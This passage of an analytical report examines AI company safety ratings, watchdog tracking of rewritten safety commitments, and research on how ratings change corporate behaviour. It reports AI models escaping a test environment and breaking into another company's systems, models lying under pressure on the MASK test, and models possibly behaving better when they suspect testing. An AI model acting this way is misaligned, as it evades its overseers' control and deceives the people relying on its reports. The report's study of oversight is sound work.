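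The table compares the results with the overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 | Score, Winter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
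| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. The institute appears to round down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a 2.66, which is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI's grade therefore dropped from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03, though the institute still calls its 2.28 a C+ in one passage of the report. The ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but in Winter 2025 less than 0.2 points separated fourth place from last. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI but dropped only one place.

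The grades reflect what companies disclose and what others have found out about them. The institute's staff could not verify the companies' claims, and they left out how well companies protect their model weights because companies rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The scores also go out of date quickly. The panel assessed OpenAI mainly on GPT-5.5, which is no longer the model behind ChatGPT.

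### From Meta's evidence to its D+

Meta received a D+ for governance and accountability, a domain with four indicators. One is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The other three concern whistleblowing: how much of the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and what has happened to people who spoke out.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. For Meta, the institute used a public harassment policy and the company's survey answers. The institute's staff scored the quality of the policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, most of them drawn from international standards, and gave zero wherever they had no information. These are Meta's averages for the five groups of criteria, calculated from the individual scores.

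| Part of the policy | Points | Meta's average | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 8 | 6.9 | 10 for multiple channels, 0 for anonymous two-way contact |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 5.7 | 10 for confidentiality, 0 for exempting safety reports from gagging clauses |
| Investigations | 5 | 1.6 | 0 for a right of appeal |
| Checks on the system itself | 5 | 2.0 | 10 for training, 0 for everything else |
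| Rules specific to AI | 4 | 7.5 | 10 for protecting reports of broken safety commitments |

Meta averages 4.7 out of 10 across the five groups. Anthropic scores highest, at 5.7, so Meta's policy looks respectable by industry standards.

Meta's record hurt it more. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir about the company. Meta said that this broke an agreement not to disparage it, and an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The sheet also cites an earlier US labour board ruling that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. An employee who knows of a dangerous AI model might reasonably expect similar treatment, even though the memoir isn't about the safety of AI models.

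On the panel's scale, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms" with limited clarity or inconsistent application, and a D means weak governance with vague roles and limited channels for reporting. Meta's policy seems closer to a C and its conduct closer to a D. One reviewer wrote that enforcing the non-disparagement agreement had lowered the company's grade, and the reviewers' grades averaged D+.

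The evidence sheet helps readers understand a grade, but they couldn't calculate the grade from it. Google's whistleblowing policy scored 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's, yet Google DeepMind got a C− for governance and Anthropic a B. The difference must come from the other indicators and how much weight each reviewer gave them. The sheet included some guidance for reviewers, such as counting evidence from the last two years twice as much as older evidence when judging how companies treat staff who speak out. But reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh a good policy against a bad record.

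### How much disagreement an average can hide

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may let reviewers grade a powerful company honestly, but it also prevents readers from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed. For example, if three reviewers' grades in a domain average 2.0 (a C), all three could have given a C, or one could have given an A+ (4.3), another a C− (1.7) and the third an F (0).

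A failing average leaves less room for disagreement among reviewers than a middling one. If three reviewers average below 0.7, which is an F, their grades add up to less than 2.1, so at most one of them can have given a grade as high as C (2.0).

The reviewers' written comments show some of their disagreement. Two praised OpenAI's risk assessment for covering the broadest range of dangers, while another praised Anthropic for testing its models for deception and the ability to automate AI research. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies.

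If one of four reviewers grading a domain raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's domain score rises by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04. That is more than OpenAI's fall since Winter 2025 and four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Closing the 0.44 gap between Meta and Z.ai would take about eleven such changes. The Index can therefore separate the top three companies from Meta, and Meta from the rest, but it can't reliably order companies that are a few hundredths apart.

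The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the experts. Readers would then know whether the experts behind a C had mostly agreed.

### Why a grade changes

A company's grade can change because the company, the indicators or the panel changed. The domain grades help separate these causes. Each cell gives the grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) followed by the grade in Summer 2026.

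| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B → C+ | C+ → B− | C+ → B− | D → D+ | B− → B | A− → B+ |
| OpenAI | B → C+ | C− → C | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | C+ → C | B → B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ → C+ | C → C | C+ → C | D → D | C− → C− | C → B− |
| Meta | D → D+ | D+ → D− | D+ → C− | F → F | D → D+ | D− → D+ |
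| Z.ai | D+ → F | D → C− | D− → D− | F → F | D → F | C− → D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D → F | D+ → C− | F → D− | F → F | D+ → D− | D+ → D |
| xAI | D → D− | F → F | D+ → D | F → F | D → F | C → D |
| DeepSeek | D → F | D+ → D− | F → F | F → F | D → F | C− → D− |

The institute kept all 35 of the Winter 2025 indicators and added two under current harms, one on serious incidents and how the company responded, and one on military use. Meta's grade for current harms fell, and reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, so the new indicator on incidents may have lowered that grade. But Meta improved in four of the five domains where the indicators stayed the same, and it had published a more detailed safety framework, so its rise probably reflects a real improvement, at least in what it documents.

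Reviewers can apply an indicator unevenly, as they did with military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence contracts. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. They criticised it for "questionable military engagements", but its grade for current harms still rose.

The panel's standards may explain some of the changes among the lower-ranked companies. DeepSeek and Z.ai fell from D to F for governance, although the sheet records no whistleblowing dispute or retaliation at either. They may have lost marks over their corporate structure, or the panel may have become less willing to give credit without evidence. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, was new to the panel, but his marks alone can't explain DeepSeek's fall from 1.02 to 0.47. If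 six reviewers had repeated the old average and he had failed DeepSeek in every domain, its score would have been 0.87.

A company's grade can also depend on which model it chooses to test. In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only biological risk trials with human participants, which test how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A year later, reviewers complained that no company had run such a trial on the model under review. That may be one reason Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell, even if its general approach to testing had not changed.

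The oddest change is in Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks, which rose from C+ to B− after the company weakened its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". A panel could still reasonably prefer Anthropic's framework overall, because it was the most detailed and provided for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But the grade alone doesn't show that Anthropic had given up one of its main promises, so a watchdog that uses the Index to follow commitments should also read the comments.

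The institute could test whether standards have shifted by asking the current panel to regrade a few evidence sheets from the previous edition. If the panel gave DeepSeek's old sheet an average of 0.5, the change in grade would be due to the panel rather than DeepSeek.

### Credit for the institute's own survey and causes

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own work or aims. One is whether a company answered the survey. The other is whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

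The institute has a good case for the survey, because the questions fill gaps in what companies publish and anyone can read the answers in the report. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the Winter 2025 edition. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that taking part "shows that they care" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But participation did not grow between the winter, when five of eight companies answered, and the summer, when five of nine did.

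A company that answers the survey gets credit for responding, and its answers also count as evidence for other indicators. Google's mark for its whistleblowing policy, for example, relied on its survey answers. Not answering may have hurt xAI, which failed to respond for the first time since the first edition and did worse in both governance and information sharing. Its practices may have got worse, or the panel may just have known less about them.

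If reviewers gave the ten indicators equal weight, the one for answering the survey would be worth up to about 0.07 points of a company's overall score. Another 0.07 points would have raised xAI's score from 0.65 to 0.72, just enough to turn its F into a D−. The true effect could be larger or smaller, since reviewers choose the weights.

The indicator on superintelligence is harder to defend. A company that tests carefully and reports honestly might still oppose a ban, for instance because it doubts that governments could enforce one. Its lower grade would then reflect disagreement with a policy rather than its safety practice or openness. The institute can reply that it grades public messaging in the same domain, and that a company's position on a ban shows how seriously it takes the danger. Reviewers are also free to ignore the indicator. Reporting endorsements separately from the grade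 would be clearer.

Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger founded the group Evitable and started a well-known public statement on AI risk. Axios pointed out that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they volunteered their time. It also accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

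If reviewers share an outlook, it is more likely to raise or lower all the grades than to change the ranking. If two of seven reviewers marked every company a full letter too low, each company's score would fall by about 0.29 points and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking would change only if the panel disliked something that some companies do and others don't.

Mistral makes roughly that complaint. It told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. Business customers can then adapt the models and add the safety controls they need, while outsiders can examine them. In Mistral's view, letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is a risk too. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a republished report by the news agency AFP, noted that the three Chinese companies in the Index also make open models and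 finished in the bottom half. (It gave DeepSeek's and Z.ai's positions the wrong way round.)

Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One rewards companies for stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is much harder once customers have the weights. But a company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether its models are open or closed. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework, but the institute found none. Mistral also did not answer the survey, although Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted it "many, many times".

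The Chinese companies could object that the Index favours the American habit of voluntary public commitments, whereas China relies more on government rules and standards. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. This helps reviewers understand why a company might not have published a document, but not what the company does in private.

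### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two other projects offer a partial check on the Index. SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, rates companies only on their published safety frameworks. It assesses how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds for them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers more of what companies do to prevent catastrophes. As of July 2026, it was last updated on 15 September 2025, so it does not cover the changes to safety frameworks in 2026.

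All three projects have ranked Anthropic first. SaferAI's 2025 ratings also placed OpenAI second, as the Index does for safety frameworks, but put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The Index's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, so SaferAI and the Index disagree only about the order of companies with similar scores.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the Index uses material from both. Its four indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and it uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked a weakness in a framework, the panel could easily have overlooked it too. The panel did its own grading, so the comparison is a better test of the panel's judgement than of the evidence it was given.

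## Detecting broken and rewritten AI safety commitments

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose in 2026 after it dropped one of its main promises. To catch such a change, someone has to record what each company has promised, with dates, and compare it with what the company then does. The Midas Project does this on its Watchtower dashboard. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes cases at four companies, so that account needs checking against the companies' own documents.

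### From a saved page to a published allegation

Detecting a changed commitment starts with saving a dated copy of every policy, because companies replace them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, to version 3.4 by 8 July. The tracker ConductAtlas (2026) stores each copy with a timestamp and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text. Changing even one word of the text produces a different hash.

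The watchdog then compares each version with the one before. Software can do this quickly, but it can't separate important changes from trivial ones. In August 2026 ConductAtlas flagged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only the news article featured on the page had changed. An important change can be just as short. One of Anthropic's security standards used to make an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff secretly working for a government. A later version widened the exception, according to Anthropic's changelog.

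Next, the watchdog matches each release with the policy in force that day. Suppose the shoe company has promised to limit work weeks to sixty hours and schedules seventy-hour weeks in May. If it had raised the limit to seventy in April, it rewrote its promise. If it raised the limit in June, it broke the promise in May and then rewrote it. As with Google's deleted pledge on weapons, someone who read only the current policy would find nothing wrong in either case.

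A watchdog should give the company a chance to reply before publishing, since the company may have a document that outsiders have missed. The Midas Project questioned Google twice about a model update in February 2026, and Google's second answer mentioned tests that the first had not. The watchdog can then publish the wording of the commitment, the event, the evidence and the reply together, so that readers can reach a different verdict from its own.

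The evidence it needs depends on what it is alleging.

| Finding | What the company did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Late | It did what it promised, but after the due date | The due date, and proof of when the document appeared |
| Disputed | It broke the promise on one reading but not on another | The full wording, how people read it before the dispute, and the facts that each reading depends on |
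| Ignored | It acted against a clear rule that was still in force | The rule, the date of the act, and a measurement the company accepts |
| Rewritten | It changed the rule before acting | Both versions, their dates and the company's reasons |

### Who pays the Midas Project

The Midas Project is a US non-profit that asks the public for donations. It refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and money from those companies' leaders. It also says it may decline any gift that could reasonably compromise its editorial independence, or appear to.

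These rules leave some cases to the group's discretion. They don't mention investors or ordinary employees, who may own shares in one AI company and benefit from bad publicity about another. The group's fundraising page doesn't identify who provides most of its money. It shows one supporter's appeal, which had raised $490 from five people for the Midas Project and another charity. Readers need to know who the large donors are, as well as whose money the group refuses, because a group can turn down OpenAI's money and still depend on someone with strong views about OpenAI.

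The Midas Project also campaigns. It says its work includes efforts to "counter corporate propaganda", so it has a reason to prefer the harsher reading of an unclear promise. Its findings may still be right, and in several of the cases below the main evidence comes from the company's own documents.

### Late: Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the 2023 White House commitments, Google promised to publish a report on every significant new model it released to the public, including the safety tests it had run. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, labelled "experimental". People with free accounts could use it within days. Google did not publish a model card until mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that the card contained little information about dangerous capabilities.

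Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that experimental models were a way to gather feedback. It planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. It published the card before then, as the model did not become generally available until June.

The three-week delay is well established, but it is less certain that Google broke its commitment. The 2023 text set no deadline for the report, so one can argue that three weeks was acceptable. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, since Google had promised reports on public releases and anyone with an account could use this model. A report is also most useful before people start using a model. The delay meant that outsiders had to wait for the test results, but it doesn't show that Google tested the model late.

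A deadline like the one in the demand to Company A, the day that outside access begins, would have prevented most of this argument.

### Disputed: OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The OpenAI case depends on a few lines in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI promised "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when its own staff used such a model on a large scale. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or getting around their controls.

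On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company said it was being cautious and lacked definitive proof. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the required misalignment safeguards and might therefore also have broken California's SB 53.

OpenAI had already answered in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. In a note there, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

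The framework gives OpenAI some support:

- The phrase about long-range autonomy does appear in the table entry for High cyber capability. But it appears in the column describing the risk, while the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition.
- A second table deals with long-range autonomy itself. The response listed there is a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in any category. Since this is the response to autonomy, OpenAI could say that it applies only to autonomous models.
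- A third table counts against OpenAI. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that a safeguards report could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm.

The third table matters most. If a lack of autonomy is an argument to make in the report, it is hard to see how it could also be a reason not to write the report. OpenAI would have had to submit its evidence on autonomy to its internal Safety Advisory Group as part of a case for the safeguards. The company acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because it reviewed the model's activity only afterwards and so couldn't prevent harm.

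Before the dispute began, at least one outsider had read the framework the same way the critics did. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and mentioned no further condition.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Some evidence in the system card suggests that the model did have such autonomy. US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage cyber operations.

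OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, chief lawyer at the campaign group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He said OpenAI could have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or updated the plan before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

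The critics have the better reading of the policy, but they haven't shown that the model had long-range autonomy or that a court would agree with that reading. It is established that OpenAI classified the model as High, lacked internal monitoring good enough for a misalignment report, and explained its narrower reading of the policy only on the day of the release. Clarifying a policy that late has much the same effect as rewriting it and applying the new version to something the company is already doing. If OpenAI had published the same sentence a month earlier, the Midas Project could have complained that the policy was weaker, but it would have had no violation to allege.

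Fortune later changed the headline on Nolan's report and moved OpenAI's denial higher in the text. When a watchdog's case depends on how it interprets the rules, it should put the company's denial near the top from the start.

### Disputed: Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its Frontier Safety Framework to running safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

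The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

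The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The jump in the score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a mode that spends longer on each problem should beat the ordinary model anyway. It would be fairer to compare the new Deep Think with the old one. Still, a 53-percentage-point increase is large enough that Google should have had to explain why it didn't count as material.

Gallagher quotes a promise to run evaluations, and Google says it ran some. Nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. The Midas Project has established that Google did not point to any new published evaluation when asked, and that its first answer left out tests it later said it had done. Both answers could be true. Google could settle most of the dispute by naming the model behind the February update and giving the dates of the additional tests. If the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro also covered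 the February version, the remaining complaint would be that Google published it a week late.

### Ignored: xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule was much easier to apply. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller one in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, so it was late even before the dispute over its contents. Under the August version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say something it believes to be false when a user or an instruction pushes it to.

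A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. It scored 71.9 per cent on MASK, nearly 22 percentage points over the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes this figure from xAI's own model card, so the watchdogs did not have to run a test that xAI could dispute. xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach in the card. It argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that its MASK score raised no serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

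This might be a sensible reason for an exception, but xAI's framework did not include one. The reason is also doubtful, because a coding model can run commands and change files, and Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater for such a model than for one that only chats.

This is the clearest breach of the five cases, yet it took about a month to reach the press. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew), published in The Information, credited AI Lab Watch with spotting the breach and said nobody had reported it before. The article came out the week California's governor signed SB 53. The law was not yet in force, so xAI had broken only a voluntary promise.

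The Midas Project's account of a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, contains a slip. Gallagher writes that the model had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but the threshold concerns lies, so this presumably means that it lied 49 per cent of the time. The lying rate can't be worked out from the honesty rate alone, because a model can also evade the question or refuse to answer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok 2, for example, lied in 63 per cent of cases, was honest in 14 per cent and did something else in the remaining 23 per cent. If Grok 4.1 Thinking had been honest 49 per cent of the time, it could have lied anywhere from zero to 51 per cent of the time, so that figure would not show whether it passed.

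The post also argues that the limit would have been a poor safeguard even if xAI had kept to it. MASK tests whether a model puts helpfulness ahead of honesty, which may reveal little about whether it would pursue aims of its own. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than usual. The limit was easy to check but probably did little for safety, so breaking it is better evidence of how xAI treats its promises than of how dangerous Grok Code Fast 1 was.

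### Rewritten: Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. It committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

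Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and published risk reports with provision for outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that two years with the policy had shown its benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

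Gallagher's account does not show that Anthropic trained or released a model in breach of the old version while it was in force. Anthropic published the new text with a date, a list of earlier versions and its reasons. Anthropic rewrote this promise, and calling it broken would be inaccurate. It would also let Anthropic avoid defending the change by truthfully replying that it had followed its policy throughout.

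Anthropic also has a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to a post by Anthropic, it covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them; the protection of model weights; and the response to safety incidents. Anthropic presents much of it as an evolution of what it had done for years under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher objects that the document sorts risks into tiers without attaching any binding protections to them.

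So in February Anthropic could drop the pledge to pause without changing the document it was legally required to follow. A watchdog that checked only Anthropic's compliance with SB 53 might have missed the change. Putting the pledge in that document would not have made it permanent either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company basically adopts a plan of its choice and is honest about it, "changing it as needed".

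### Whether a promise that can be rewritten is worth having

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). If staff found that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have to slow down while its competitors carried on, at great commercial cost, and the people running the tests would know this. Karnofsky thought the pressure was real, but he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

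Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave *TIME* magazine a simpler reason. He said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause by one company may not make anyone safer if its rivals release equally dangerous models a few months later.

Critics answer that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that the promise gives no assurance if the company revises it in those situations. Hermle and Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Their argument about investors applies even to a company that sincerely wants to pause.

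The critics are mostly right about assurance. Suppose outsiders see a 10 per cent chance that a company will build a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then rewrite its promise and carry on. The promise would lead to a pause in 2 per cent of all cases, and the company would go ahead with the dangerous model in 8 per cent. That is better than nothing, but it is far less assurance than the promise's wording implied. Since February 2026, outsiders have had good reason to expect a high chance of a rewrite from any company in a close race.

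Karnofsky's point is about whether the tests can be trusted. If dropping the pledge means that Anthropic reports its models' abilities more frankly, outsiders may learn more from the weaker policy than they did from the stronger one. They can check this by comparing the company's risk reports with what outside reviewers find. But a company has reason to play down its models' abilities even without a promise to pause, because bad test results can alarm customers and regulators. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and dealt with this pressure directly by giving the tests to independent evaluators.

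Kaplan's reason supports making a promise that depends on named rivals doing the same, like the shoe company's expensive changes, rather than making no promise. A rule on changes would also help. A company could promise that any weakening of its policy will take effect six months after publication and never apply to a model already in training. If it then weakened a rule to release a model the following week, it would be breaking a promise as well as rewriting one, and a watchdog could show this with two dated copies of the policy.

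### The wider retreat from pausing

Axios reported that reviewers for the AI Safety Index said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed commitments to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts".

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI still promised that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds because OpenAI writes the standards itself, but the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly,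 judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

The promise came into question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several experts thought the incident met the definition of Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the level, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

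Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he noted that OpenAI could disagree because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind. Under a second criterion, which doesn't mention severity, a model also qualifies as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. The dispute would then be over whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was hardened, and the framework defines neither term precisely.

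The attack also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue again that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. But the attack involved different models from GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI then slowed at least some of its work. On 7 August, it decided that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical. On 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while a significant amount remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model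 was Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether it had specified the standards for Critical before it continued work. It listed strict requirements on 18 August, but outsiders would need a dated copy of the standards to know whether they existed on 7 August. OpenAI had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described an update as future work. This didn't breach a promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but it meant that the company was facing its highest level of risk with rules it had expected to update by then.

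By the end of November OpenAI was proposing that all AI developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI has not said what it will do if its rivals refuse, and a watchdog could ask now, before OpenAI has a model waiting for release.

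## Whether being rated or watched changes what companies do

Grading companies and saving dated copies of their policies achieves little if companies behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. The best evidence on this comes from studies of pollution. US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can compare a company's rating with what its factories later released.

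### How polluters responded to a bad rating

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies and the environmental ratings that KLD Research & Analytics sold to investors. KLD first covered a limited set of large companies, then added many more. The added companies hadn't asked for a rating, and KLD chose them for reasons unrelated to anything they had just done about pollution, so the expansion worked somewhat like an experiment.

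The researchers compared companies whose first KLD rating was poor with companies that got a more mixed rating or were never rated. The poorly rated companies later improved their environmental performance more than the others. Most of the extra improvement came from companies in highly regulated industries and from those that could improve cheaply. This fits the earlier model, in which the shoe company changes only when changing costs less than the damage it avoids.

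Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A factory that usually emits 100 tonnes may emit 120 in a bad year and get a poor rating for it. If it emits 100 tonnes the next year, its emissions have fallen by 17 per cent even though it changed nothing. A comparison with unrated companies removes this effect only if they had also just had a bad year. But chance alone wouldn't obviously make companies in regulated industries improve more, so the pattern of responses supports the view that the ratings mattered.

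The comparison could also understate the effect, because unrated companies may clean up too if they expect to be rated. Sharkey and Bromley found that as KLD rated more of a company's peers, the company cut its toxic emissions even if KLD had not rated it, but only in highly regulated industries.

A good rating may lead a company to behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourably rated companies went on to behave less responsibly. Perhaps their managers thought they had done enough, or worried that investors would think they were spending too much on good works. A company rated in an unusually good year would also tend to return to its usual level, as the factory did after its bad year. If the finding is right, a watchdog should keep checking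 the companies it praises.

A rating also has to measure the right thing. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel checked whether KLD's ratings predicted what companies did later. Companies with more "concerns" against them later had slightly more pollution and regulatory violations, but "strengths" did not accurately predict either. A company could therefore have improved its rating by adding strengths without reducing its pollution.

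### Publishing the harmless numbers

Companies can also look more open than they are by choosing what to publish. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, call this selective disclosure, and measured it at 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each company they calculated

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of environmental damage those indicators cover.

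Their example is a railway company that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, or 81 per cent. Those 22 cause only 51 per cent of its environmental damage, so its selective disclosure is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

Suppose the railway had previously published only ten of the 22. On a rating that counted indicators, publishing the other twelve would raise its score from 37 to 81 per cent. The public would learn something new, but the trains would be no cleaner and the railway would still be keeping its worst pollutants secret.

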